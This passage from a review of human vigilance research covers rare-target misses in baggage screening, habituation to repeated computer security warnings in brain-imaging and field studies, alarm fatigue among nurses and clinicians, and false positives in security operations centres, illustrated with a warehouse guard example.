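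Wolfe and his co-workers replied with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage, in which letting participants correct their answers did not remove the effect. The difference in images probably explains much of the disagreement. Fleck and Mitroff showed well-separated objects on a white background, so participants could identify a hammer at a glance. In a packed bag, a screener may never recognise the weapon and so would not know to correct her answer.

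Wolfe and Van Wert then tested the opposite case, in which 98 per cent of simulated bags contained a target. If people erred only because they rushed the frequent answer, they should have rushed "present" here. According to the abstract, partly reproduced in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), false alarms rose but the frequent "present" answers did not speed up. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity changes two separate thresholds, the criterion and how long a person searches before giving up.

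### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show whether a searcher's eyes ever landed on a missed target. According to Wolfe, radiology researchers distinguish three kinds of miss. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the person examines it at length and still doesn't report it. Researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common in X-ray reading, though that finding isn't specific to rare targets.

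Rarity seems to add many misses in which the observer never looks at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of baggage studies, reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites work by Peltier and Becker in which observers missed many rare targets because they never inspected them. A key for correcting mistaken responses could not recover these misses, because the observers had not seen the target.

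Early quitting does not fully explain the low-prevalence effect either. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) combined ordinary search with a version in which pictures appeared in rapid succession. The program set the pace in the rapid version, so nobody could end a search early. As the title indicates, the researchers attributed part of the effect to perception itself.

An undo button would help a warehouse guard who silences the buzzer and realises a moment later that the picture showed a man, but it would not help if she never looked at the corner where he was standing. Her employer could use an eye tracker on the monitor to distinguish the two errors, but only if someone had planted the man as a test.

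### How large the shift is, and what feedback does

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30 per cent of displays contained a target with one in which 40 to 60 per cent did. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g), subtracting the rare condition from the common one. A negative value for the criterion therefore means that people needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare.

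Rarity had a very large effect on the criterion by the standards of psychology (g = −1.80, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). It had no clear effect on sensitivity, or how well people could tell targets from other items (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shifted further when the gap between the two conditions was wider, and novices and professionals did not differ reliably.

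The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results but not weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because they lacked the data. They still expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction, though some may find one close to zero.

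The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when people received feedback after every answer than when they received none. When targets are rare, people learn from nearly every message that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. The interval around the estimate runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the additional shift could be slight. Studies with and without feedback may also have differed in other ways. Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication.

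Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem, because many reviewers outside the laboratory rarely learn whether they were right. This warning applies more to a screener than to the guard, who learns that an alarm was false when she walks to the fence.

### When people widen the category instead

Levari and colleagues (2018) reported an apparently opposite result. They showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. The change occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

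In signal detection theory, these people adopted a more lenient criterion, whereas observers in the baggage experiments adopted a stricter one. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Lyu and colleagues (2021) that helps to explain the difference. In judgements like those about the dots, people widened the category when they received no feedback and narrowed it when they did. Papesh and colleagues had people match unfamiliar faces, a task that resembles checking a visitor's pass, and found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback.

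Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to visual search. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and either 80 or 20 per cent of the displays contained a T. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare, and stopped searching sooner on displays without one. The 98 who received no feedback did not reliably miss more when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms. The study was a conference poster by one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, and even its rare targets, which appeared in one display in five, were much more common than those in airport screening.

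Other evidence that people widen the category during search is weaker. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and on abnormal blood cells in which withholding feedback wholly or mostly removed the strict criterion but did not reliably make people more lenient than usual. The blood-cell study found this in both experts and novices.

People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, yet misses in their experiment tripled. But they had warned participants that tools would usually be rare, and they announced before each set of 200 pictures how common tools would be. The radiologists in the clinic had no immediate feedback on each case either, but they knew from experience that few women in a screening programme have cancer. People's beliefs about the base rate seem to matter more than feedback after each answer.

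A stricter criterion is therefore most likely when people, like the guard at the north fence, know that threats are rare and have a fairly definite idea of what one looks like. A wider category is most likely when the items differ only by degrees and nobody tells the reviewer whether she was right. Suppose a second guard watches recordings of the car park for "suspicious behaviour" and never hears what became of her reports. If the prowlers stop coming, she may start to report a man who takes a long time to find his keys. Her employer might conclude from the steady flow of reports that she is still alert and, wrongly, that the car park is still dangerous.

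### Rare threats and repeated anomalies

None of these experiments closely reproduces the guard's situation. The baggage studies varied how often a target appeared, but their harmless pictures differed from one another, whereas at the north fence the same bush trips the same sensor every night. The rarity of burglars and the repetition of false alarms could each make the guard miss a burglar, and an experiment that varies only rarity cannot measure the effect of repetition. Mackworth's pointer repeated the same ordinary step about 7,000 times in a watch, but that step was the background to the task and not a warning that might have meant something.

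An experimenter could separate the effects of rarity and habituation by giving every participant the same number of intruders and harmless alarms. For half the participants, one bush would cause all the harmless alarms, and for the rest, each alarm would have a different cause. Both groups should miss equally many intruders if only rarity matters, but the first group should miss more if people habituate to the repeated alarm. The first group could also miss fewer, because someone familiar with the bush might notice at once a man standing beside it.

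The experiments are also short. Fleck and Mitroff's lasted about 80 minutes, and one of the longer ones simulated camera surveillance for two hours. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants in the surveillance experiment missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two occurred in the two hours. Sessions of this length can show a decline within one watch, but not one that builds over months of shifts.

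The use of volunteers matters less for the low-prevalence effect, since radiologists and newly trained screeners show it too. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants worked for 15 dollars or course credit, and missing a target such as a hammer put no one in danger. A working guard might be more careful because of the stakes and supervision, or less careful after years of uneventful nights.

Finally, most of the rare conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of displays. Researchers need enough targets to count the misses, which limits how rare they can make them. The same limit applies to studies of ways to reduce the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn. Fleck and Mitroff could show each participant 20 rare tools among 1,000 pictures in about an hour. At the warehouse, with one intrusion in 10,000 hours, a guard would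 have to watch without a break for almost 23 years to see 20 intrusions.

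## Experiments on repeated computer security warnings

Studies of computer security warnings vary how often a warning is repeated. An experimenter can show one person the same warning many times and record whether she still looks at it and whether she still follows its advice.

Many early studies only inferred habituation from behaviour. In a study by Krol and colleagues (2012), summarised by Vance and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 per cent of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Such explanations are weak evidence if habituation happens outside awareness. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tested whether people noticed a change. They showed a dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents, and only 14 per cent of people recognised the change at once. In a follow-up with four rates of exposure, showing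 the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. A guard who has seen the same bush on her screen every night for a month may likewise overlook a man beside it.

### What a brain scan can show

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for habituation using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve-cell activity. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply when people saw a warning a second time and kept falling with later exposures. In its summary, *Why your brain shuts down when you see a security alert* (2015), the security-training company KnowBe4 mentions a large overall drop after 13 exposures. The team scanned 25 people for a related paper in 2016.

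Neuroscientists call this decline repetition suppression. To measure it, they divide the brain into cubes about 3 millimetres wide and estimate how much each cube's signal rises each time a person sees the same image. They also mix in images that appear only once to check for fatigue, which would weaken the response to those images too.

A weaker signal does not prove that the person ignored the warning. Neuroscientists still debate what causes the decline. Nerve cells may respond less while they recover from earlier activity. Another explanation, close to Sokolov's account, is that the brain predicts the image and reacts mainly when the prediction is wrong. Recognising a familiar image may also take less work. A person could therefore pay less attention to a warning and still obey it, because she recognises it and has already decided what to do.

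In 2017 Vance, Kirwan and colleagues argued in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that the root cause of habituation is an obligatory biological response, not wilful carelessness. The scans support the claim that the decline is automatic, but they do not show that the decline causes people to click through warnings, because they do not measure behaviour.

### Five days of scans

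The 2015 scans covered a single session, so they could not show whether people recover overnight. In the longer experiment, which Vance and colleagues described in full in 2018, 15 young adults were scanned at the same time each day for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of each warning.

Each of the 40 warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of them looked the same every time. The other 20 had a different addition each time: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers call these changing warnings polymorphic. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day.

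On the first day, participants made an average of 9.1 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one point) on each warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen by 19 per cent to 7.35. Within a day, each repeat of a warning reduced the average by about a quarter of a fixation, so the three repeats reduced it by about three quarters. By the next day, participants had regained 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half of what they had lost.

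Brain activity also recovered overnight during the first part of the week, but there was no significant recovery on the fifth day. A night's rest might help less as the week goes on, although a direct test found weaker recovery over time only in the eye movements, not in the brain scans.

Changing the warnings slowed the decline in fixations but did not stop it. Each repetition within a day reduced fixations by 0.31 for the fixed warnings and 0.20 for the changing ones. The changing warnings did not produce a larger overnight recovery. Some of them also drew fewer fixations from the start, because people could not keep their eyes on a moving box. The researchers therefore compared how fast fixations declined, which made the totals less important.

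Memory may explain some of the decline. Participants had to read a warning the first time they saw it to rate its severity, but by the fourth time they could repeat their rating after a glance. This would be harmless as long as the warning stayed the same, but dangerous if a familiar-looking warning described a new threat. The experiment did not test whether people would notice the new threat.

### Three weeks of app permissions

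To test whether repetition also makes people less likely to obey warnings, Vance and colleagues recruited 134 students for a field experiment. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install three apps from an online store on their own phones and rank the apps. The researchers ran the store but told the students they had no connection with it and could not vouch for its apps.

Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording through the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of these four, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list before they began. The researchers measured adherence, the share of risky apps that the students refused.

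The analysis covered the 102 students who took part for at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and about 37 per cent of the warnings contained a risky permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students. For the other 47, its appearance changed each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated, over the three weeks.

| | Fixed appearance | Changing appearance |
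|---|---|---|
| Scanner: fixations lost per repetition within a day | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Field: risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Field: risky apps refused after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

Across both groups, adherence fell from 87 to 64 per cent. Among students who saw the fixed warning, each additional warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by only about 2.7 per cent. But the average student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, enough to lower that group's refusal rate from nearly nine in ten to just over half.

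In the scans, visual activity fell steeply at the second exposure. Obedience fell gradually, and students who had already seen several warnings still refused most risky apps. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and warnings, but it suggests that brain activity can drop sharply well before obedience does.

The students also recovered somewhat between days. Their odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day as without one, which would raise an even chance of refusing to about 69 per cent. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval running from no recovery to roughly a fivefold rise in the odds. Any recovery was too small to prevent the decline over three weeks.

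The false-alarm effect could explain part of that decline. No student came to harm from installing a risky app, so the students may have learnt to distrust the warnings. Comparing the groups helps to separate this effect from habituation. Installing risky apps was equally harmless in both groups, so distrust alone does not explain why one group refused 21 percentage points more of them at the end. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings is harder to attribute, because it could reflect distrust, habituation to permission warnings in general, or waning interest in the task.

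The changing warnings also included movement, which may have made people wait or look regardless of novelty. The two groups started at the same level, which counts against this explanation, but a third group that saw one animated warning throughout would have tested it properly. The 32 students who dropped out early could also have affected the result. If changing warnings annoyed people into quitting, the students who remained in that group may have been unusually patient.

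An earlier experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) offers some independent support. When they moved the buttons in a security warning to random positions, people ignored the warning less often in risky situations. The researchers too credited reduced habituation. But moving the buttons also breaks the habit of clicking in one place, so the improvement does not prove that people noticed the warning more.

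### Whether importance protects a warning

Ideally, people would habituate to trivial signals but keep responding to important ones. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) compared security warnings with neutral screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel. Twenty-two people aged 20 to 27 saw 20 warnings and 20 screenshots six times each, and 20 other screenshots once each. To keep their attention on the task, participants pressed a key to show whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience.

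The scans showed 15 areas where the response changed with repetition. It fell steadily across all six showings in 13 of them and rose in the other two. Those two belong to the default mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people engage less with a task, so the rise may mean that participants' minds were wandering.

Three areas towards the front of the brain responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots. One was the right anterior insula, which other studies have linked to expecting something bad. But responses to warnings and screenshots declined at similar rates in all three areas. In parts of the visual system, responses to screenshots declined faster, though they were also stronger overall. The screenshots were on average about four times as large as the warnings, and the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

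Importance therefore seems to have raised the response without slowing its decline. The higher initial response may still have been useful. In the right anterior insula, the response to a warning's sixth showing did not differ reliably from the response to a screenshot people had never seen. But this advantage may not last, because the earlier five-day experiment found that activity in the insula on both sides of the brain fell from one day to the next.

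A study of 22 people could easily miss a moderate difference between the two rates of decline. The participants also knew that the warnings were mock images and did not concern their own computers. People might habituate more slowly to a warning about a danger they believed was real.

The field experiment suggests that even such warnings lose much of their effect. At the end of the three weeks, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at an average of 6.03 on a seven-point scale, and about the safe ones at 1.97. They still knew which permissions were dangerous, but they refused far fewer of the apps that requested them.

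A warning's importance also differs from the intensity that slows habituation in animal experiments. A very loud noise is intense even if no one thinks about it, but people have to read a line about credit card charges to know it is important, and those who have seen the box dozens of times may no longer read it.

### Spread from everyday notifications

People may also ignore a security warning they have never seen before if it looks like notifications they dismiss all day. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) provided the first large-scale evidence in *Trained to accept?*, showing 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the long terms people accept when installing software. Polite requests and button labels that stressed that the choice was free made them less likely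 to consent.

Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements had taught people to click "accept" without thinking. Their experiment, which used a very large sample, showed that the dialog's appearance affected users' decisions. But they varied the dialog, not users' past experience with such agreements, so they could only infer the role of habituation.

In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues varied how many notifications people saw before a security warning. They asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, with ten seconds for each picture and a small deduction from their bonus for each mistake. After each picture, a notification showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue". At one point a security warning appeared instead, apparently from one of the websites that supplied the pictures. Half the participants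 saw the warning after their first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after 14 notifications.

Each person saw only one of four security warnings. Two of them, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on, closely resembled the score notification. The other two, which concerned saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside a document), looked quite different. Clicking through was the less safe choice. The table shows the percentage of people who did so for each warning, calculated from the published odds. An odds ratio above 1 means people were more likely to click through after the notifications.

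| Warning | Resembles the notification? | Clicked through, no notifications | Clicked through, after 14 | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes, most | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
| Install add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open macros | No | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

The result for the location request is fairly clear, but the result for the add-on is weaker because its interval includes 1 and it was significant only on a one-sided test. The save-program warning provides little evidence about behaviour either way, because only about two people in each group of 60 clicked through it. The warnings differed in content as well as appearance. A request to save a program may have seemed out of place in a picture-sorting task, which could have made people more cautious regardless of how many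 notifications they had dismissed.

Participants also moved the mouse about 37 per cent faster over warnings that came after the notifications. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They responded to the picture no faster after 14 notifications than at the start, so general tiredness or haste probably does not explain the change. The researchers acknowledge, though, that people may have become absorbed in the task or learnt where to click.

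Response times suggest that habituation may have spread further than the researchers concluded. After the notifications, people answered the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner, the add-on request about 0.7 seconds sooner and the save-program warning about half a second sooner. Vance and colleagues treat the last result as no change, but they report a p-value of 0.021, which would normally count as significant. Only the macro warning showed no sign of faster answers. A distinctive appearance may therefore reduce the spread of habituation without blocking it completely.

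Vance, Eargle and colleagues returned to the question in a 2025 paper, also titled *The Fog of Warnings*. It reports two field experiments and one imaging experiment in which habituation again spread from notifications to warnings. Making warnings look different reduced the spread, as did requiring an action other than the usual click. The 2019 paper had left the second remedy for future research. The researchers argue that habituation may spread even when a person can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If they are right, training people to recognise warnings would not be enough.

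The 2025 paper extends the earlier finding beyond a five-minute online task, but it is not an independent replication because the same five researchers wrote both papers. Most of the imaging evidence also comes from overlapping groups of authors, and the participants were mainly young people at universities. The studies by Böhme and Köpsell and by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues matter partly because other teams ran them and found compatible behaviour using other methods.

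### From computer users to guards

A computer warning usually interrupts something else the user wants to do, whereas responding to alarms is part of a guard's job. If the students ignored warnings mainly because the warnings got in their way, a guard might habituate less than they did.

BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes research in which people paid the most attention to security messages that appeared at a natural pause, such as after a video or while a page was loading. A guard watching a quiet screen has many such pauses, but she may lose this advantage if the buzzer sounds while she is signing in a driver or answering the telephone. A person who approves an AI agent's requests is more like a computer user interrupted during a task, because each request holds up work she wants done.

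However, interruption cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in the scanner had no videos to watch or apps to install. Their task was to look at the images and rate every warning, yet their eyes and brains still responded less with repetition. This result is the best reason to expect habituation in guards as well. But it shows only that people look less, not that they miss more threats or stop following instructions, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the field experiment does.

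The finding that students' obedience fell should be applied to guards with more caution. Refusing a risky app slowed a student down, because she had to find another one before she could finish the day's task, whereas a guard who walks to the fence does not fall behind with her work. A guard also has more at stake than the students, who had been told only that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

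In other respects the students had an easier job than the guard. Each warning stated plainly whether the app was requesting something dangerous, and in more than a third of the warnings it was. The guard's buzzer gives no such detail, and nearly all her alarms are false, so she has much more reason to expect that nothing is wrong. The effects of rarity and distrust could therefore add to her habituation, even if she takes her job more seriously than a student takes an app store.

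Habituation probably spreads between similar signals at a guard post too, though these experiments all used images on screens rather than sounds. A guard may hear a delivery door, a radio with a low battery and a reversing lorry beep many times a night. If those beeps resemble the fence buzzer, she could become less responsive to the fence alarm even in a month when it hardly ever sounds. An employer who counted only fence alarms would then underestimate how much repetition she had heard.

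## Measurements in hospitals, security operations centres and airports

Hospitals supply the best field data on how people respond to repeated alarms. A bedside monitor can store every alarm with the heart tracing that triggered it, so experts can later judge whether the alarm was true. Electronic patient records also store whether a doctor accepted or dismissed each alert. The monitor does not record when a nurse checks on the patient, but researchers can film that. A warehouse owner, by contrast, may have only a list of the times when a buzzer sounded.

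### How many alarms a hospital produces

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

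Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds against the stored tracings and found that 88.8 per cent were false. This figure does not describe all 2.5 million alarms, and one patient with a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads produced 45 per cent of the alarms they checked. The share of false alarms also varied widely by kind, from about 97 per cent for a slow ventricular rhythm to 67 per cent for a stopped heart and 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal quivering of the heart. A nurse who trusted every kind of alarm equally would make the same mistake as a guard who judges the south sensor by the north sensor's record.

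Even a true alarm often required no action. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Of these, 502 were true, but 334 of the true alarms came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

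The case most like the bush at the north fence involved a patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's upper alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues measured how many alarms staff were exposed to, not how they responded. They do mention a 2010 death at another hospital, where several low-heart-rate alarms preceded a patient's cardiac arrest and no one working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. But staff may have noticed the alarms, dismissed them and then forgotten them, in which case they would give the same answer afterwards as if they had never noticed.

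Many alarms also end before anyone could reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who still notices every alarm may therefore learn to wait half a minute before getting up, because most will have stopped by themselves.

### How quickly nurses respond

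In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether a heavy load of alarms slows nurses' responses. They filmed 210 hours of care given by 36 nurses to 40 patients at a children's hospital. They classed an alarm as nonactionable if it was wrong or did not call for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 87 per cent of alarms were nonactionable, as were 99 per cent on the general ward.

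The researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. They included only types of alarm that could signal an emergency, and only when no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they counted the patient's nonactionable alarms over the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes. The last column comes from a statistical model fitted to the times.

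| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Modelled response time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 (1.9–3.8) |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 (4.0–6.7) |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 (4.3–12.7) |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 (6.3–9.1) |
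| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 (9.6–13.3) |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 (11.0–20.1) |

The modelled time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the lightest to the heaviest load. The differences between the middle and heaviest loads were not statistically significant.

In the ward's observed times, nurses under the heaviest load answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly sooner than under the lightest load, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. The delays were uneven, whereas simple habituation might predict a slightly slower response to every alarm.

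Factors other than habituation could explain this result. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. Slow responses could also partly cause the higher counts of earlier alarms. If a sensor slips off a child's foot while the nurse is busy elsewhere, the monitor may keep sounding until she returns. Her absence then lengthens the response times and adds to the count of earlier alarms.

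The count also doesn't separate repetition from overall alarm load. It treats 80 alarms for the same loose sensor like 80 alarms of different kinds, and it leaves out alarms from the nurse's other patients, of whom a ward nurse typically had one to three. However, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, which gave only the room number and the word "monitor". These messages were nearly the same each time, like the buzzer the guard hears for both a bush and a burglar.

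Nurses who respond slowly to harmless alarms may still respond quickly to emergencies. A larger study at the same hospital, with 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses, provides some evidence of this. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. The average for all alarms was seven minutes according to the hospital and 10.4 minutes according to HealthExec.

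This result counts against the idea that nurses had become equally unresponsive to every alarm. They seem to have used other information, such as the kind of alarm and what they knew about the child, to decide which ones to answer quickly. However, the estimate is based on very few alarms. The result is also less reassuring for security work, because a burglar may deliberately imitate a harmless trigger such as the bush, whereas medical emergencies involve no deliberate disguise.

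The larger study also found that nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than others. The experienced nurses may have habituated over the years, or the newer ones may not have learnt which alarms they could leave. If the cause is long-term habituation, a count over two hours would miss most of it. Response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift, which could reflect tiredness, a vigilance decrement or habituation.

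Surveys can't settle the matter, because people may be poor judges of their own habituation and some use "fatigue" to mean annoyance. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 70 German nurses rated their own alarm fatigue, and those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more of it than those who worked fewer. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff felt no fatigue because the alerts in the hospital's record system were too ineffective to rely on, and a questionnaire would record that as a good result.

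### Repeated prescribing alerts

The best attempt to separate repetition from workload comes from doctors' offices. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of electronic records from 112 physicians and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

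The researchers compared two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert because they have seen it before, which is close to habituation. An overloaded clinician needs fewer useless alerts or simpler work, whereas a desensitised one might respond to an alert that looked new.

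An alert counted as repeated if the same clinician received it about the same patient more than once in a year. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26 per cent of reminders and 32 per cent of drug alerts. The table shows how often clinicians accepted reminders, comparing those below and above the median on each measure. The last column adjusts for the other measures. A ratio below 1 means acceptance fell as the measure rose.

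| Measure | Accepted, below median | Accepted, above median | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | 1.01 per 100 visits (1.00–1.02) |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 0.70 per extra reminder (0.60–0.82) |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 0.90 per 5 percentage points (0.86–0.95) |

Repetition therefore mattered even among clinicians who received the same number of reminders per visit. If repeats made up 20 per cent of one clinician's reminders and 40 per cent of another's, and the two were otherwise alike, the second would accept about a third fewer (0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66). The number of visits made no detectable difference, but it is a rough measure of workload, because a part-time doctor with few visits a year may be just as rushed during each visit as a full-time one.

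The link with repetition does not prove habituation either, because clinicians may have been sticking to a decision they had already made. A doctor who has already discussed a vaccine with a patient who refuses it has good reason to dismiss the next reminder unread. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 87.9 per cent of later ones about the same matter, compared with 51.9 per cent when they had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 per cent. The records cannot show whether clinicians still read the alerts they overrode.

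Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation more directly by following six newly introduced reminders month by month. If novelty had made the reminders effective, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only one reminder followed this pattern, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and its acceptance probably declined because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the evidence did not support desensitisation.

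That conclusion is reasonable for these six reminders, but it does not rule out habituation in general. The typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year in the same software. If habituation spreads between similar messages, as it did from notifications to warnings in the computer experiments, clinicians may have been partly habituated to a new reminder before they first saw it, and there would then be no early peak to find. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden further desensitisation. They also cite Embi and Leonard (2012), who found that doctors' responses to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

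The drug alerts are less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, and that rate could hardly fall further. A low acceptance rate also does not imply a high error rate, since many overrides are medically correct. The researchers had no way to review more than a million alerts to find out which overrides were wrong.

When a message appears may also matter. Most of the reminders came up when a clinician opened a patient's record. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a record with one specific goal and having no time for an alert about something else. This is more like a computer user clicking through a warning to get back to work than a guard watching a quiet screen.

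### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Its analysts triage alerts, deciding which to investigate. Their work resembles a guard's more closely than nursing does, because someone may be trying to deceive them.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, asked analysts about the quality of their alarms. The study is qualitative, so the figure in its title is not a measured rate. Analysts used "false positive" for more than detection errors. Many of the alarms they described were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator may copy thousands of files at midnight to make a backup. At the warehouse, a cleaner who comes through the north gate at five every morning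 would be a benign trigger, because the sensor correctly detects a person but he is allowed to be there.

A more accurate sensor would not remove this kind of alarm, because the guard needs to know who is due at the gate and an analyst needs to know what is normal in that organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore recommend alarms that analysts can interpret. Benign triggers are also the exceptions that an intruder would most like to copy. Someone who steals the administrator's password and copies the files at midnight sets off an alert that her colleagues have dismissed many times before.

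The best independent measurement of alert volume comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked with a real operations centre and analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, which over four years averages about 79,000 a day, or 55 a minute. They also had reports on 227 confirmed attacks, but these went back to 2002, so only some fall within the period of the alerts. The title separates successful attacks from attempts, a distinction that also matters for guards, since a prowler who finds the door locked has not committed a burglary but is not a false alarm either.

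Nobody can read 55 alerts a minute, so most of them cannot have received individual attention. An analyst cannot habituate to an alert that never reached her screen. If a centre leaves half of its alerts uninvestigated, the cause may be a shortage of staff, a deliberate filter or a loss of attention, and the percentage alone does not show which.

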